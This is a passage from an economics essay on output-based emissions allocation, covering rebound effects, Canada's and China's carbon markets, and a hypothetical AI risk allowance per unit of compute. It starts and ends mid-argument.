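If total sales had stayed the same, fuel use would have fallen to 3,191,000 gallons. The actual saving was only about 14 percent as large, because the manufacturer sold 395 more cars. A large car burns as much fuel as 1.67 small ones. The manufacturer added 1.55 small cars for each large one it gave up, and total fuel use would have risen if it had added more than 1.67.

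Kwoka thought an increase unlikely in practice, but he found signs that manufacturers used prices this way. Before the standards took effect, a large car cost 1.5 to 1.6 times as much as a small one at the three companies that made true large cars. Most manufacturers seem to have raised that ratio considerably at the start of the 1978 model year, the first under the standards. Ford also rationed its least efficient engines.

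Kwoka developed the argument in a 1983 article for a monopolist manufacturer facing linear demand. Holland and colleagues, who name that article as a forerunner of their own, show that the same thing can happen in a competitive industry with demand and supply curves of any shape.

### Growth that would have come anyway

The example industry's intensity has fallen from 1 to 0.8, so its total returns to its old level once output reaches 125 units. The standard raises the price a little, which lowers output to 95, so demand has to grow by 30 units at every price to bring output to 125.

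Suppose demand grows by 50 units. Without the standard, the industry would make 150 units and emit 150 tonnes. With it, the industry makes 145 units and emits 116 tonnes. Emissions are 16 tonnes higher than before the standard existed, but 34 tonnes lower than they would be without it. None of the increase is rebound, because the standard still keeps output 5 units below what it would otherwise be.

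A regulator can use the 34 tonnes to judge whether the standard works, but if the budget is 100 tonnes, the total is still 16 tonnes over it, whatever the cause.

Some governments may want this flexibility. Holland and colleagues list it as one political advantage of a fuel standard, because a fixed cap can come under pressure when demand jumps. Their example is RECLAIM, the Los Angeles area's emissions market. During California's electricity crisis, critics argued that its rigid limits had contributed to high power prices, and the market nearly collapsed.

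### Credits sold outside the group

Even with identical firms and steady demand, total emissions may not fall if the industry can trade permits with a capped market elsewhere. Fischer (2003), *Combining Rate-Based and Cap-and-Trade Emissions Policies*, proves that unrestricted trade between a rate-based system and a capped one raises their combined emissions whenever their products are neither substitutes nor complements.

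A firm under the standard could always ignore the outside market and operate as before, so it trades only if that lowers its costs. Competition passes the saving on to buyers, who buy more. Each additional unit earns additional allowances, while the capped market's allowances stay the same. Combined emissions rise by the standard times the additional output.

This works in both directions. In the example industry, allowances cost $50 when firms trade only with each other. Suppose the firms can also trade in a capped market so large that their trades don't affect its price.

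| Price in the capped market | Industry's intensity | Product price | Output | Industry's own emissions | Allowances it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside trade | 0.8 | $105 | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| $25 | 0.9 | $103.75 | 96 | 87 | 77 |
| $100 | 0.6 | $100 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| $200 | 0.2 | $60 | 140 | 28 | 112 |

When allowances cost $25, firms buy them from the capped market and pollute more. At $100, they clean up further and sell their spare allowances. Combined emissions rise in both cases because someone eventually uses every allowance the industry receives.

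At an allowance price of $200, the industry's units are 80 percent cleaner than they would be without a policy, and its own emissions have fallen from 100 tonnes to 28. But firms earn so much from selling allowances that they sell their product for $60, down from $100 before regulation. They make 140 units, receive 112 allowances, and sell 84 of them to polluters in the capped market. Combined emissions from the industry and that market are 12 tonnes higher than if the industry had faced no rule and the capped market had received no allowances from it.

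Trade can lower emissions if the two systems' products compete. For example, trade might make the capped sector's products cheaper and draw customers away from the sector under the standard. The sector under the standard would then receive fewer allowances.

Fischer describes an early British scheme in which most manufacturing sectors had targets per unit of output, while 34 companies had accepted fixed limits. Those companies could sell allowances to the sectors but couldn't buy from them, which kept the additional allowances from reaching firms under a fixed limit. But by Fischer's proof, the permitted sales would also raise combined emissions, as in the $25 row.

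### Improving a ratio by changing what goes into it

Firms can also lower a ratio by increasing its denominator without cleaning anything up. Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency's worry that a factory can meet a limit on pollution per unit of water by using more water. Helfand calls limits per unit of output or input "dilution" standards. She finds that a firm uses more inputs, produces more and earns less profit under these standards than under a limit on total emissions that results in the same amount of pollution.

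Holland and colleagues name her later article, *Standards versus Standards* (Helfand, 1991), as the other forerunner because it found that a limit on pollution per unit of output could increase total pollution.

Holland and colleagues say that their analysis applies to any policy that regulates a rate when its real target is a level. Their example is the No Child Left Behind Act, which required a certain percentage of American public school students to pass standardized tests. A school can raise its pass rate by teaching better or by having fewer weak students take the test. Some of those students would have passed, so the pass rate can go up while the number of students who pass goes down.

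They doubt that primary and middle schools have much control over who takes the test, but they cite evidence that some schools respond this way. In South Africa, the pass rate on the school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the total number of passes fell slightly. Researchers attributed part of this to political pressure on schools to raise their pass rates. After Florida introduced a new exam, schools there became more likely to reclassify low-performing students as disabled, which exempted them from testing.

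## What have Canada's and China's intensity systems done to output and emissions?

Regulators in Canada and China set an emissions intensity and let total emissions vary with production. Emissions from the power plants in China's market have grown since trading began in 2021, while Canada's national emissions have fallen by about a tenth since 2005. Neither figure shows how much output the allowances subsidized, because demand, technology and other policies also changed. The most detailed estimates of that effect come from simulations.

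### Ten systems in one country

According to the Government of Canada's December 2025 discussion paper *Driving effective carbon markets in Canada*, the country has ten separate pricing systems for large industrial emitters, and Alberta has used output-based pricing since 2007.

| Type of system | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Federal output-based pricing | Manitoba, Prince Edward Island, Yukon, Nunavut |
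| Provincial output-based pricing | British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Ontario, New Brunswick, Nova Scotia, Newfoundland and Labrador |
| Cap-and-trade | Quebec, which shares a market with California |
| Emissions tax with rebates | Northwest Territories |

Provinces may design their own systems if they meet minimum national standards, which officials call the "federal benchmark". Here "benchmark" does not mean allowances per unit of output. If a province falls short, the federal government can impose its own system there, and it returns the money it collects to that province.

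Canada's intensity systems are compulsory for 595 facilities, which emit 252 million tonnes a year, or 36 percent of the national total. Alberta generally covers only facilities that emit at least 100,000 tonnes a year, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

Under the federal formula, most standards tighten each year by 2 percent of their original level. A facility whose production grows by slightly more than 2 percent a year therefore keeps the same emissions limit, and one that grows faster gets a higher limit every year.

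### Credits that sell below the official price

The minimum national carbon price in 2026 is 95 Canadian dollars a tonne. A facility can pay this to the government instead of buying credits, so nobody would pay more than $95 for a credit, but the market price can fall far below that.

In Alberta, credits recently sold for $30 to $40, a discount of roughly 60 percent. Steven Haig of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian think tank, gave this range to members of Parliament on 23 April 2026 (Standing Committee on Environment and Sustainable Development, *Evidence*, 2026).

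The steel mill is an example of the discount's effect. In 2026 it emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and its standard is 1.656 tonnes.

| Per tonne of steel | Credits at $95 | Credits at $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price on all emissions | $190 | $70 |
| Implicit output subsidy | $157 | $58 |
| What the owner actually pays | $33 | $12 |
| Saving from avoiding one tonne of CO2 | $95 | $35 |

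When credits cost $35 a tonne, both the subsidy and the charge it offsets are smaller, and the owner's net cost falls from $33 to $12 per tonne of steel. The low price raises output by making expansion more profitable. It also raises emissions intensity, because projects that would cut emissions for $50 or $80 a tonne are no longer profitable.

Mark Purdon, a political scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, told the same committee that large emitters pay about $10 a tonne on average, citing research by the Canadian Climate Institute. If every facility faced a price of $95 for an extra tonne, free allocation would be returning almost 90 percent of the charge. If the actual price is nearer $35, free allocation returns about 70 percent, and cheap credits account for the rest of the gap between $95 and $10.

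Credits become cheap when facilities earn more of them than other facilities need. Generous standards add to this surplus, as do offset credits from projects outside the system. The government now says that firms' large banks of saved credits are also pushing prices down in some provinces.

Federal officials try to prevent this by requiring each province to show, with a forecast, that demand for credits will exceed supply every year at the minimum national price. The 2022 assessment covered 2023 to 2030 and gave only limited weight to banked credits, partly because most provincial systems were new. The forecast is hard to make because it depends on future production, technology and other climate policies. Fischer identified the same difficulty for a regulator who adjusts a standard to reach a total emissions target.

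In *One Federation, Many Prices*, a report for the C.D. Howe Institute, Rivers (2026) calls the demand test subjective and opaque, and blames it for overly generous standards and low credit prices. He proposes a national minimum price for credits that leaves provinces free to choose their standards. A price floor would restore much of the incentive to clean up, but total emissions would still depend on production.

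### The 2026 review

The federal government opened a review of its minimum standards on 19 December 2025 (Environment and Climate Change Canada, *Government of Canada launches engagement to strengthen industrial carbon pricing*, 2025). The government proposes in its discussion paper that yearly demand for credits should be large enough to absorb any that would otherwise expire, and should exceed new supply by at least a third of the credits already banked. If firms in a province held 9 million banked credits, for example, the province would have to plan for demand to exceed new supply by at least 3 million credits a year.

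The government is also considering an additional buffer of demand, in case production or technology develops differently from the forecast. It acknowledges that this could raise firms' costs.

The Canadian Climate Institute, a research body that gets three-quarters of its funding from the federal government, modelled the proposal and found it insufficient. In *Outcomes Not Optics* (2026), the institute asks Ottawa to judge provinces on observed prices and compliance data instead of a one-time assessment of their systems' designs.

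Provinces had also been departing from the national price. *Response to Driving Effective Carbon Markets* (2026), a submission by the campaign group Environmental Defence Canada, notes that Alberta had frozen its price at $95 and that Saskatchewan was charging its industries nothing.

So far the main result of the review is a lower price path. Ottawa published it in May 2026, together with an agreement that commits Alberta to the same prices. ICAP's *Canada publishes new carbon price trajectory* (2026) compares the old and new figures:

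| Year | Previous plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $110 | $95 |
| 2027 | $125 | $100 |
| 2028 | $140 | $100 |
| 2029 | $155 | $100 |
| 2030 | $170 | $115 |
| 2035 | – | $130 |
| 2040 | – | $140 |

If the mill's standard keeps tightening at the same rate, it will be 1.512 in 2030. At a carbon price of $170, the owner of the unreformed mill would have paid $83 per tonne of steel, and at $115 the owner pays $56. The new path does give firms a price beyond 2030, which Haig and his colleague Aaron Cosbey had asked for because industrial investments last for decades.

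The rest of the revised standards were due later in 2026, according to the legal bulletin *Canada's Carbon Markets In Transition* (Mondaq). Early that December, the government reaffirmed its commitment to stronger industrial carbon markets (Western Standard, *Carney unveils new net-zero agenda backed by billions of dollars*).

### The argument for counting totals

Purdon wants Canada to replace output-based pricing with a cap on absolute emissions, modelled on Quebec's system. He thinks a cap offers a better environmental guarantee and would be easier to check. Some Canadian facilities have their own confidential standards, and outsiders often can't tell what a firm pays per tonne, whereas Quebec publishes its auction results.

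Quebec's last auction before the hearing cleared at about $40 a tonne, close to the price of Alberta's credits. Even when allowances are cheap, Quebec's emissions can't exceed the number of allowances and offsets available, including those that firms have banked, whereas Alberta's system has no such limit.

Capped markets can also have too many allowances. Purdon acknowledged the European market's low prices in its early years and said that Quebec and California were still dealing with overallocation. He recommends a rule that automatically adjusts the number of allowances for sale, like the one the European Union has had since about 2018.

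None of the other witnesses backed a cap. Cosbey called the existing systems a model because they reward cleaner firms while protecting them from foreign competition, and Haig wanted higher credit prices within those systems. Catherine Swift, who leads a coalition of manufacturers and other businesses, opposed industrial carbon pricing altogether.

Ottawa and the provinces are now considering a different reform, linking carbon markets across Canada. A working group on the idea first met in October 2026, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Federal, provincial, and territorial governments launch working group to boost cooperation* (2026). The group includes every province, so it could consider linking Quebec's capped market with its neighbours' output-based ones. Fischer proved that unrestricted trade between two such systems raises their combined emissions if their products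 neither compete with nor complement each other. Many Canadian factories compete across provincial borders, so the result might not hold in Canada, but the working group would need to check.

### Canada's emissions

Canada's emissions were 10.3 percent below their 2005 level in the latest government figures, cited in CityNews' *Canada won't even hit 2030 emissions target by 2050, new study suggests* (2026). The target for 2030 is a cut of 40 to 45 percent. Emissions barely fell in 2024, and Prime Minister Mark Carney now expects a cut of about a quarter by 2030 (Global News, *Canada 'on track' to cut emissions but won't reach climate goals*).

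These numbers are a poor guide to what output-based pricing has done, because it covers only about a third of national emissions and other policies have changed. The Canadian Climate Institute's forecasts have worsened partly because the government dropped the consumer carbon price and moved to repeal its electric vehicle mandate. In June 2026 the institute also found that the agreement with Alberta would do little to reduce emissions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026).

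Cosbey cited the institute's analysis that industrial pricing is Canada's most effective climate policy. That could well be true even if the output subsidy makes the policy less effective than it could be. A facility that halves its emissions intensity and expands output by a tenth still cuts its emissions by 45 percent.

To isolate the subsidy's effect, a researcher would need each facility's standard and the credit price it faces, along with comparable facilities outside the system. The standards are partly confidential. Third parties estimate credit prices for Alberta, but little or no price information is public in the other output-based systems, and most provinces report results at least a year late. The discussion paper proposes publishing prices and trading volumes, which would make such a study easier.

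Canada is moving further towards an intensity-based approach to oil and gas. Carney's government is cancelling a planned cap on the sector's emissions but keeping the industrial carbon price. Its new climate agenda also uses the sector's emissions intensity as one indicator of progress, and intensity can fall while the sector's total emissions rise.

Rick Smith, the institute's president, defends the new indicators because they show current changes, while emissions data arrive a year or two late. Julia Levin of Environmental Defence objects that the indicators are voluntary, while Canada's emissions targets are legally binding.

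### How China sets its allowances

China's environment ministry publishes an allocation plan for each period. Its power-sector plan for 2023 and 2024, *2023、2024年度全国碳排放权交易发电行业配额总量和分配方案*, still allocates allowances by emissions intensity and is meant to encourage large, efficient units, gas-fired units and plants that also supply heat.

Suppose a coal plant has a benchmark of 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, emits 0.85, and faces an allowance price of 80 yuan. Each megawatt-hour uses up allowances worth 68 yuan and earns the plant free allowances worth 64. The owner pays the difference of 4 yuan, compared with 68 if the allowances were auctioned.

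In July 2026 the ministry released a draft plan for 2025 and 2026. Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* (2026), from a Chinese coal-industry news service, describes these changes:

- The ministry would lower the overall power-sector benchmark by 0.35 percent in 2025 and again in 2026.
- Plants get extra allowances for running at part load to balance the grid, which burns more fuel per megawatt-hour. Only plants running below 50 percent of capacity would still get them, where the threshold had been 65 percent.
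- Firms could no longer carry surplus allowances over to later years.
- The government would begin to charge for some allowances, which no earlier plan had mentioned.

A cut of 0.35 percent a year is small compared with normal changes in production. If the covered plants generated 3 percent more electricity each year, their total allocation would still grow by 2.6 percent a year.

### Steel, cement and aluminium

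China added these industries to its market in 2025, raising the market's coverage from about 40 percent of the country's emissions to more than 60 percent, according to *2025年全国碳市场交易数据分析及各季度运行报告* (2026), a market review by the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics.

Under the ministry's work plan for the expansion, *全国碳排放权交易市场覆盖钢铁、水泥、铝冶炼行业工作方案*, each firm received allowances equal to its verified emissions for 2024, the first year. Another tonne of CO2 therefore brought another allowance, so firms had no financial reason to avoid emitting it. The rule let firms practise measuring and reporting, but it probably didn't change their output or intensity.

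For 2025 and 2026, a firm's allowances depend on its output and on how its intensity compares with other firms'. The ministry intends each industry's allowances to roughly match its emissions, so a typical steelmaker pays almost nothing, while cleaner ones can sell allowances to dirtier ones. This should shift production towards cleaner mills.

The ministry issued the final plan on 2 September 2026 and left the approach for steel, cement and aluminum unchanged, according to Mysteel's *China issues 2026 carbon allowance plan for steel, cement, aluminum sectors* (2026). Sxcoal's account of the draft describes allowances "tied directly to output with no absolute cap". Purdon had told Canada's parliamentary committee, citing ICAP, that China's system was among the new ones based on absolute caps. That description fits the government's stated plan to start tightening the total from 2027.

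The final plan also provides for gradual coordination with China's policies on industrial capacity and output, which could matter a lot for rebound. If the government limits how much steel a mill may make, an output subsidy can't raise its output above that limit, though it would still raise the mill's profits.

The allowance price fell from 97 yuan per tonne at the start of 2025 to about 75 at the start of 2026. This also reduced the subsidy, which at a benchmark of 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour fell from 78 to 60 yuan per megawatt-hour. The price then rose to almost 80 yuan by the end of March 2026. DICP's *2026年一季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2026) attributes part of the rise to firms stocking up on allowances before the rules tighten.

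Shanghai runs a local carbon market. The city set a total of 80 million tonnes for 2026 but still allocates many allowances by output. For data centres, it sets a benchmark per unit of electricity that their computing equipment uses.

### Why China's rising total doesn't prove a rebound

Emissions from the power plants in China's national market rose 16 percent, from about 4.5 billion tonnes a year when trading began in 2021 to about 5.2 billion in 2024. But we can tell little from this increase about whether the benchmarks caused it.

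China's electricity consumption grew by nearly a fifth over the same three years, and plants would have burned more coal to meet that demand even without the market. The government also adds new plants to the market as they open, so part of any increase in covered emissions can come from those additions.

A benchmark should reduce generation slightly compared with no policy, so a cap at the same allowance price is a more useful comparison.

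The size of the difference depends on assumptions, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose electricity sells for 400 yuan per megawatt-hour and buyers use 0.3 percent less of it for every 1 percent increase in price. The coal plant's 4 yuan would reduce consumption by 0.3 percent, while an auction would add 68 yuan and reduce it by about 5 percent. If all covered plants resembled this one, the difference would be about 250 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

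That is large, but much smaller than the 700-million-tonne rise. It also overstates the effect if regulated electricity prices stop plants from passing on their costs.

### What the simulations find

In a 2019 working paper, the source of the 47 percent cost gap, Goulder and colleagues make this comparison in more detail for the power sector. They model Chinese power plants that differ in technology and intensity, with emissions falling by the same amount under both policies.

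Most of the gap comes from the implicit output subsidy, which makes electricity prices rise less under the standard than under cap-and-trade. Some generators produce more than they would without the policy, because they receive more allowances than they use.

Trading also shifts less generation to cleaner plants when there are several benchmarks. Suppose an old plant emits 0.95 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a new one 0.85. With a single benchmark of 0.85 and a price of 80 yuan per tonne, the old plant pays 8 yuan per megawatt-hour and the new one pays nothing, which moves generation to the new plant. If the old plant gets its own benchmark of 0.95, neither pays, and the incentive to shift generation disappears. Goulder and colleagues note that separate benchmarks can still help a government protect particular regions or companies.

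In their 2025 model, which includes existing taxes, the gap nearly disappears in the early years, so the 47 percent is not a good estimate of the cost of China's market today.

Both models calculate what cost-minimizing firms would do, not what Chinese plants did, but many Chinese power companies are state-owned and sell at regulated prices. A causal estimate would have to compare regulated plants with similar unregulated ones and separate changes in output from changes in intensity. Neither the Canadian discussion paper nor the Chinese allocation plans contain such an estimate.

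The Swedish plants that stayed just below the threshold for the nitrogen oxide charge are direct evidence that firms adjust production in response to such rules. But those plants produced less because of the scheme, so they can't be used to measure how much the refund encouraged operators of larger boilers to produce more. Nor can a fall in Sweden's emissions per unit of energy, since the refund affects output.

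### Leakage, competitiveness and growth

Regulators knowingly accept the subsidy, mainly to limit leakage. If a carbon price makes Canadian steel more expensive, customers may buy from a country without a carbon price, moving production and emissions abroad. The Canadian government gives this as a reason for its system's design.

The condition from Fischer and Fox gives the amount of leakage needed to justify the subsidy on these grounds alone. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $95 of harm and foreign mills emit 2 tonnes per tonne of steel, so that each tonne of foreign steel does $190 of harm. A Canadian mill's subsidy at full price is $157 per tonne of steel, so leakage would justify it if foreign mills replaced at least 83 percent of the lost output. In an industry whose customers can't easily buy abroad, foreign producers would replace a much smaller share, and the subsidy would be too large.

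Canada's standards only partly reflect such differences. Cosbey and Haig note that the federal system tightens standards by 2 percent a year for most industries, however exposed they are. In modelling for IISD that assumed high carbon prices, tightening faster for less vulnerable industries could achieve the same emissions cuts by 2040 with 12,000 more jobs and $2.6 billion more GDP. An advocate of the system paid for this simulation, but the result is consistent with the theory that the subsidy should depend on the risk of leakage.

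There is little direct evidence from Canadian firms. Swift told the committee that none of her coalition's dozen or so board members had an American facility ten years ago, and that half now do. She also blamed other taxes, regulation and the state of the economy, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of carbon pricing.

Carney takes the opposite view for car makers, calling the carbon price's effect on their competitiveness "very marginal", according to Western Standard's *Carney defends climate agenda following passage of Bill C-39*. But the effect may be small because firms pay for so few of their emissions. Low leakage under output-based allocation would be expected whether the subsidy worked or the risk was never large.

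Production can also move within a country. The Canadian government worries that if only large facilities pay, smaller competitors gain an advantage. It is considering a national threshold of either 25,000 or 10,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The lower threshold would cover 1,395 facilities instead of 765, but only 9 million more tonnes of emissions, so its main benefits would be fairer competition and a market with more traders.

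The leakage argument is weaker for Chinese electricity because very little of it crosses the border. Cheap power in China matters mainly for growth and for the factories that use it. Goulder and colleagues find that smaller electricity price increases also reduce leakage from those factories, but the smaller increases protect all electricity users, including shops and households that can't move abroad.

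The European Union has begun to charge importers for the emissions behind goods such as steel and aluminium. It reduces the charge only by the carbon price that the foreign producer actually paid, so a Canadian or Chinese mill with a large free allocation can expect a higher charge on its exports to Europe. This offsets part of what the mill saves on those exports through output-based allocation.

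## What would an AI risk allowance per unit of compute reward?

Cement makers heat limestone in a kiln to make clinker, then grind the clinker with other materials into cement. Making clinker produces more than 90 percent of the industry's emissions. A company can cut them by running a cleaner kiln or by replacing some of the clinker in its cement with slag or coal ash. Replacing clinker has been the main source of cuts so far.

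A regulator who allocates allowances by output has to decide which product to count. *Solving the clinker dilemma with hybrid output-based allocation* (Branger and Sato, 2017) shows that counting either clinker or cement alone causes problems.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of cement, 72 percent of it clinker, and its kiln emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. The EU's benchmark is 0.766 allowances per tonne of clinker, and Branger and Sato put a comparable benchmark for cement at 0.45 per tonne of cement. The owner can make 120 tonnes less clinker by using substitutes or importing that clinker. Either way, the plant emits 96 tonnes less CO2. The owner's gain depends on how many free allowances the plant loses by making less clinker.

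| Allowances per tonne of | Net gain from using 120 tonnes less clinker | Net gain from importing 120 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinker | 4 | 4 |
| Cement | 96 | 96 |
| Clinker, with a bonus for a low clinker share | 96 | 4 |

Under the clinker rule, the owner avoids 96 tonnes but loses 92 free allowances, and so has almost no reason to use substitutes. Under the cement rule, the owner keeps the full 96, but importing clinker, which only moves the emissions abroad, pays just as well as using substitutes. Branger and Sato propose the hybrid in the last row, but they acknowledge that it still gives builders no reason to use less cement.

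The clinker rule also rewards owners of the cleanest kilns for putting more clinker into their cement. A kiln that emits 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker receives 0.066 more allowances than it uses for each tonne it makes.

There is evidence that cement makers respond to incentives of this kind. The EU halved a plant's free allocation if its production fell below half its historical level. *EU ETS free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) estimates that in 2012 companies made 6.4 million tonnes of extra clinker, 5 percent of EU output, to stay above such thresholds. A working-paper version reports that some of it went into exports and that the clinker content of cement rose. A threshold is a much stronger incentive than a steady payment per tonne, because the last few tonnes can save half the allocation. The 5 percent is therefore a poor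 guide to how much extra clinker a proportional rule would cause.

### Compute as the denominator

Compute is the number of calculations that chips perform, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Like clinker in cement, it is an input. Customers pay for what a model can do, and catastrophic risk presumably depends on those capabilities, who uses the model and how well it is protected.

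Compute is still tempting to count because a FLOP is the same in any data center, whereas capabilities vary in kind. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, that a relatively small number of large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance.

Developer A in the earlier example imposed 100 units of risk with 100 units of compute and received 200 allowances at a benchmark of 2. If its engineers found a way to train an equally capable, equally safe model with 50 units of compute, its risk would still be 100, but its measured risk intensity would double and its allocation would fall to 100, leaving it no allowances to sell.

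A could also run calculations that serve no purpose. If compute costs $1 million per unit and allowances cost $600,000 each, A receives two allowances worth $1.2 million for every wasted unit and makes a profit of $200,000. Waste is profitable whenever the implicit output subsidy (the allowance price times the benchmark) exceeds the cost of the compute. Clinker is a better denominator in this respect, because an unnecessary tonne of clinker still causes emissions and uses up allowances. Pointless compute adds no risk and uses up no allowances, so the developer keeps the whole subsidy.

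To disallow such work, an inspector would have to recognize useless training, which looks harder than recognizing training. Barnett writes that the tools for telling training apart from other uses of chips still need to advance beyond prototypes.

Allowances per unit of training compute would penalize companies for training models more efficiently. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI would then probably have received fewer allowances for the stronger model. DeepSeek would have been penalized too, since it seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months using less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

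Some people might welcome this. Barnett worries that algorithmic progress will eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for governments to notice, and wants the option of restricting research that speeds it up. A rule that makes efficiency less profitable would discourage some of that research. I doubt the effect would be large, since a cheaper training run still saves the developer money, and the same rule would reward larger clusters.

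### How fast the ratio moves on its own

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean a fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of its speed vary widely. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

If A trains the same model one year later, with the same safeguards and the same risk of 100, its position depends on which estimate is right.

| Algorithmic progress in a year | Compute A needs | Risk per unit of compute | Allowances at a benchmark of 2 | Surplus or shortfall |
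|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 200 | +100 |
| 1.6 times | 63 | 1.6 | 125 | +25 |
| 3 times | 33 | 3 | 67 | −33 |
| 6 times | 17 | 6 | 33 | −67 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 60 | 3 | −97 |

The model's safety is the same in every row. A regulator could raise the benchmark each year to compensate, but would need to know which row applies.

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one capability scale and assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

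capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

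The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone implies a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 estimate less but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The other rows measure somewhat different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6 when he holds data and model size fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that several estimates are around 3 or 4, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 60 is the top of a range of 16 to 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. The paper tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level, often one that others have already reached. It also counts improvements made after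 the main training run, which the older estimate of 3 leaves out.

A single correction for all developers might not work even with good data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tests innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, these innovations and others from the literature together explained less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large training runs. The 2025 version of the paper attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such changes, the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, the same discovery lowers a large developer's compute needs much more than a small one's, and a regulator would need a different correction for each.

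Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. If the benchmark stayed the same, a developer that kept pace would get five times as many allowances each year. The regulator would have to cut the benchmark by 80 percent a year to keep that developer's allocation constant, compared with Canada's usual cut of 2 percent a year.

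How fast the benchmark should fall depends on whose compute the regulator looks at. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A benchmark that fell by 60 percent a year would offset that growth, but a developer's allocation would still double if its compute rose fivefold in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

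Growth can also make risk per unit of compute fall without any safety work. If a developer uses five times as much compute and algorithms that are six times better, and the resulting model is four times as risky as the last one, risk intensity falls by 20 percent. If the model is ten times as risky, intensity doubles. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how risk changes with either input, so a change in the ratio is weak evidence of how careful a developer is.

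Holding compute constant would not stop capability from growing either. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the frontier's recent pace of 0.55. A developer could make that gain with no change in its allocation.

### Training compute and running compute

So far, compute has meant the compute used to train a model. Developers also use compute to run models for customers (inference), and a regulator would have to decide whether training, inference, or both should earn allowances.

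A year of queries and a large training run may take similar amounts of compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that an average query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOPs and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion queries a day. That comes to about 7 × 10^26 FLOPs a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists in its summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. The query estimate is rough and leaves out the longer answers of reasoning models.

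A FLOP of training and a FLOP of inference relate differently to risk. Training compute helps determine what a model can do, while inference compute mostly reflects how much people use it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. Somebody who stole such a model and used it to plan an attack could use very little compute. An allowance per FLOP of inference would go mainly to developers with a lot of ordinary traffic, most of it probably harmless.

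Counting only one kind of compute would encourage developers to shift work into it. Reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer during use, so a developer can reach some capabilities with less training and more inference. If only inference earned allowances, the subsidy would favor that approach. Developers also spend compute on experiments that never lead to a released model, and they would have an interest in how the regulator classified that compute.

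### A proposal that allocates by FLOP

Bornstein and Bedi's paper comes closest to working out an allowance per unit of compute, though it is about energy rather than safety. They want to reduce AI's emissions and help academics and small companies compete. Their system would cover only inference, because they think capping all computing would harm research.

Each company would receive free allowances for the power its chips use:

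allowances = FLOPs × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark, B, is a number of watts per FLOP. The assistance factor, C, is normally 1, but a regulator could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. A company that uses E watts per FLOP and holds A allowances can perform F = A/E FLOPs.

Bornstein and Bedi call this cap-and-trade. But the output in the formula is the number of FLOPs each company uses, which has no ceiling, so the scheme is output-based allocation without an absolute cap. They warn that under credit programs, which also lack a cap, total emissions can rise as an economy grows.

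It also has the same weakness as the clinker rule. A company can save energy with chips that use less power per FLOP, like a cleaner kiln, or with models that need fewer FLOPs per answer, like cement with less clinker. If a company exactly at the benchmark halves its FLOPs per answer, its energy use and its allocation both halve, so it gains no allowances to sell. Bornstein and Bedi praise DeepSeek for cutting computation in roughly this way.

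### Putting the allocation rule into the proof

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that their system makes companies compute less. A company performs x FLOPs, which improves its model's performance but costs a per FLOP. It maximizes

−1/x^k − ax

where k describes how quickly performance improves with computing. Without any system, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

They then give the company an allowance of F FLOPs and let it sell what it doesn't use, or buy more, at a price of b per FLOP. Each FLOP now costs a plus the b that the company could have earned by selling it, so the best choice is x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always lower than when each FLOP costs only a.

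The algebra is correct if F is a fixed number. Under their own allocation formula, though, F grows with x. Bornstein and Bedi do not make this substitution, and the results from here on are an addition to their model:

F = xBC/E

FLOPs sold = F − x = x(BC/E − 1)

The company therefore maximizes

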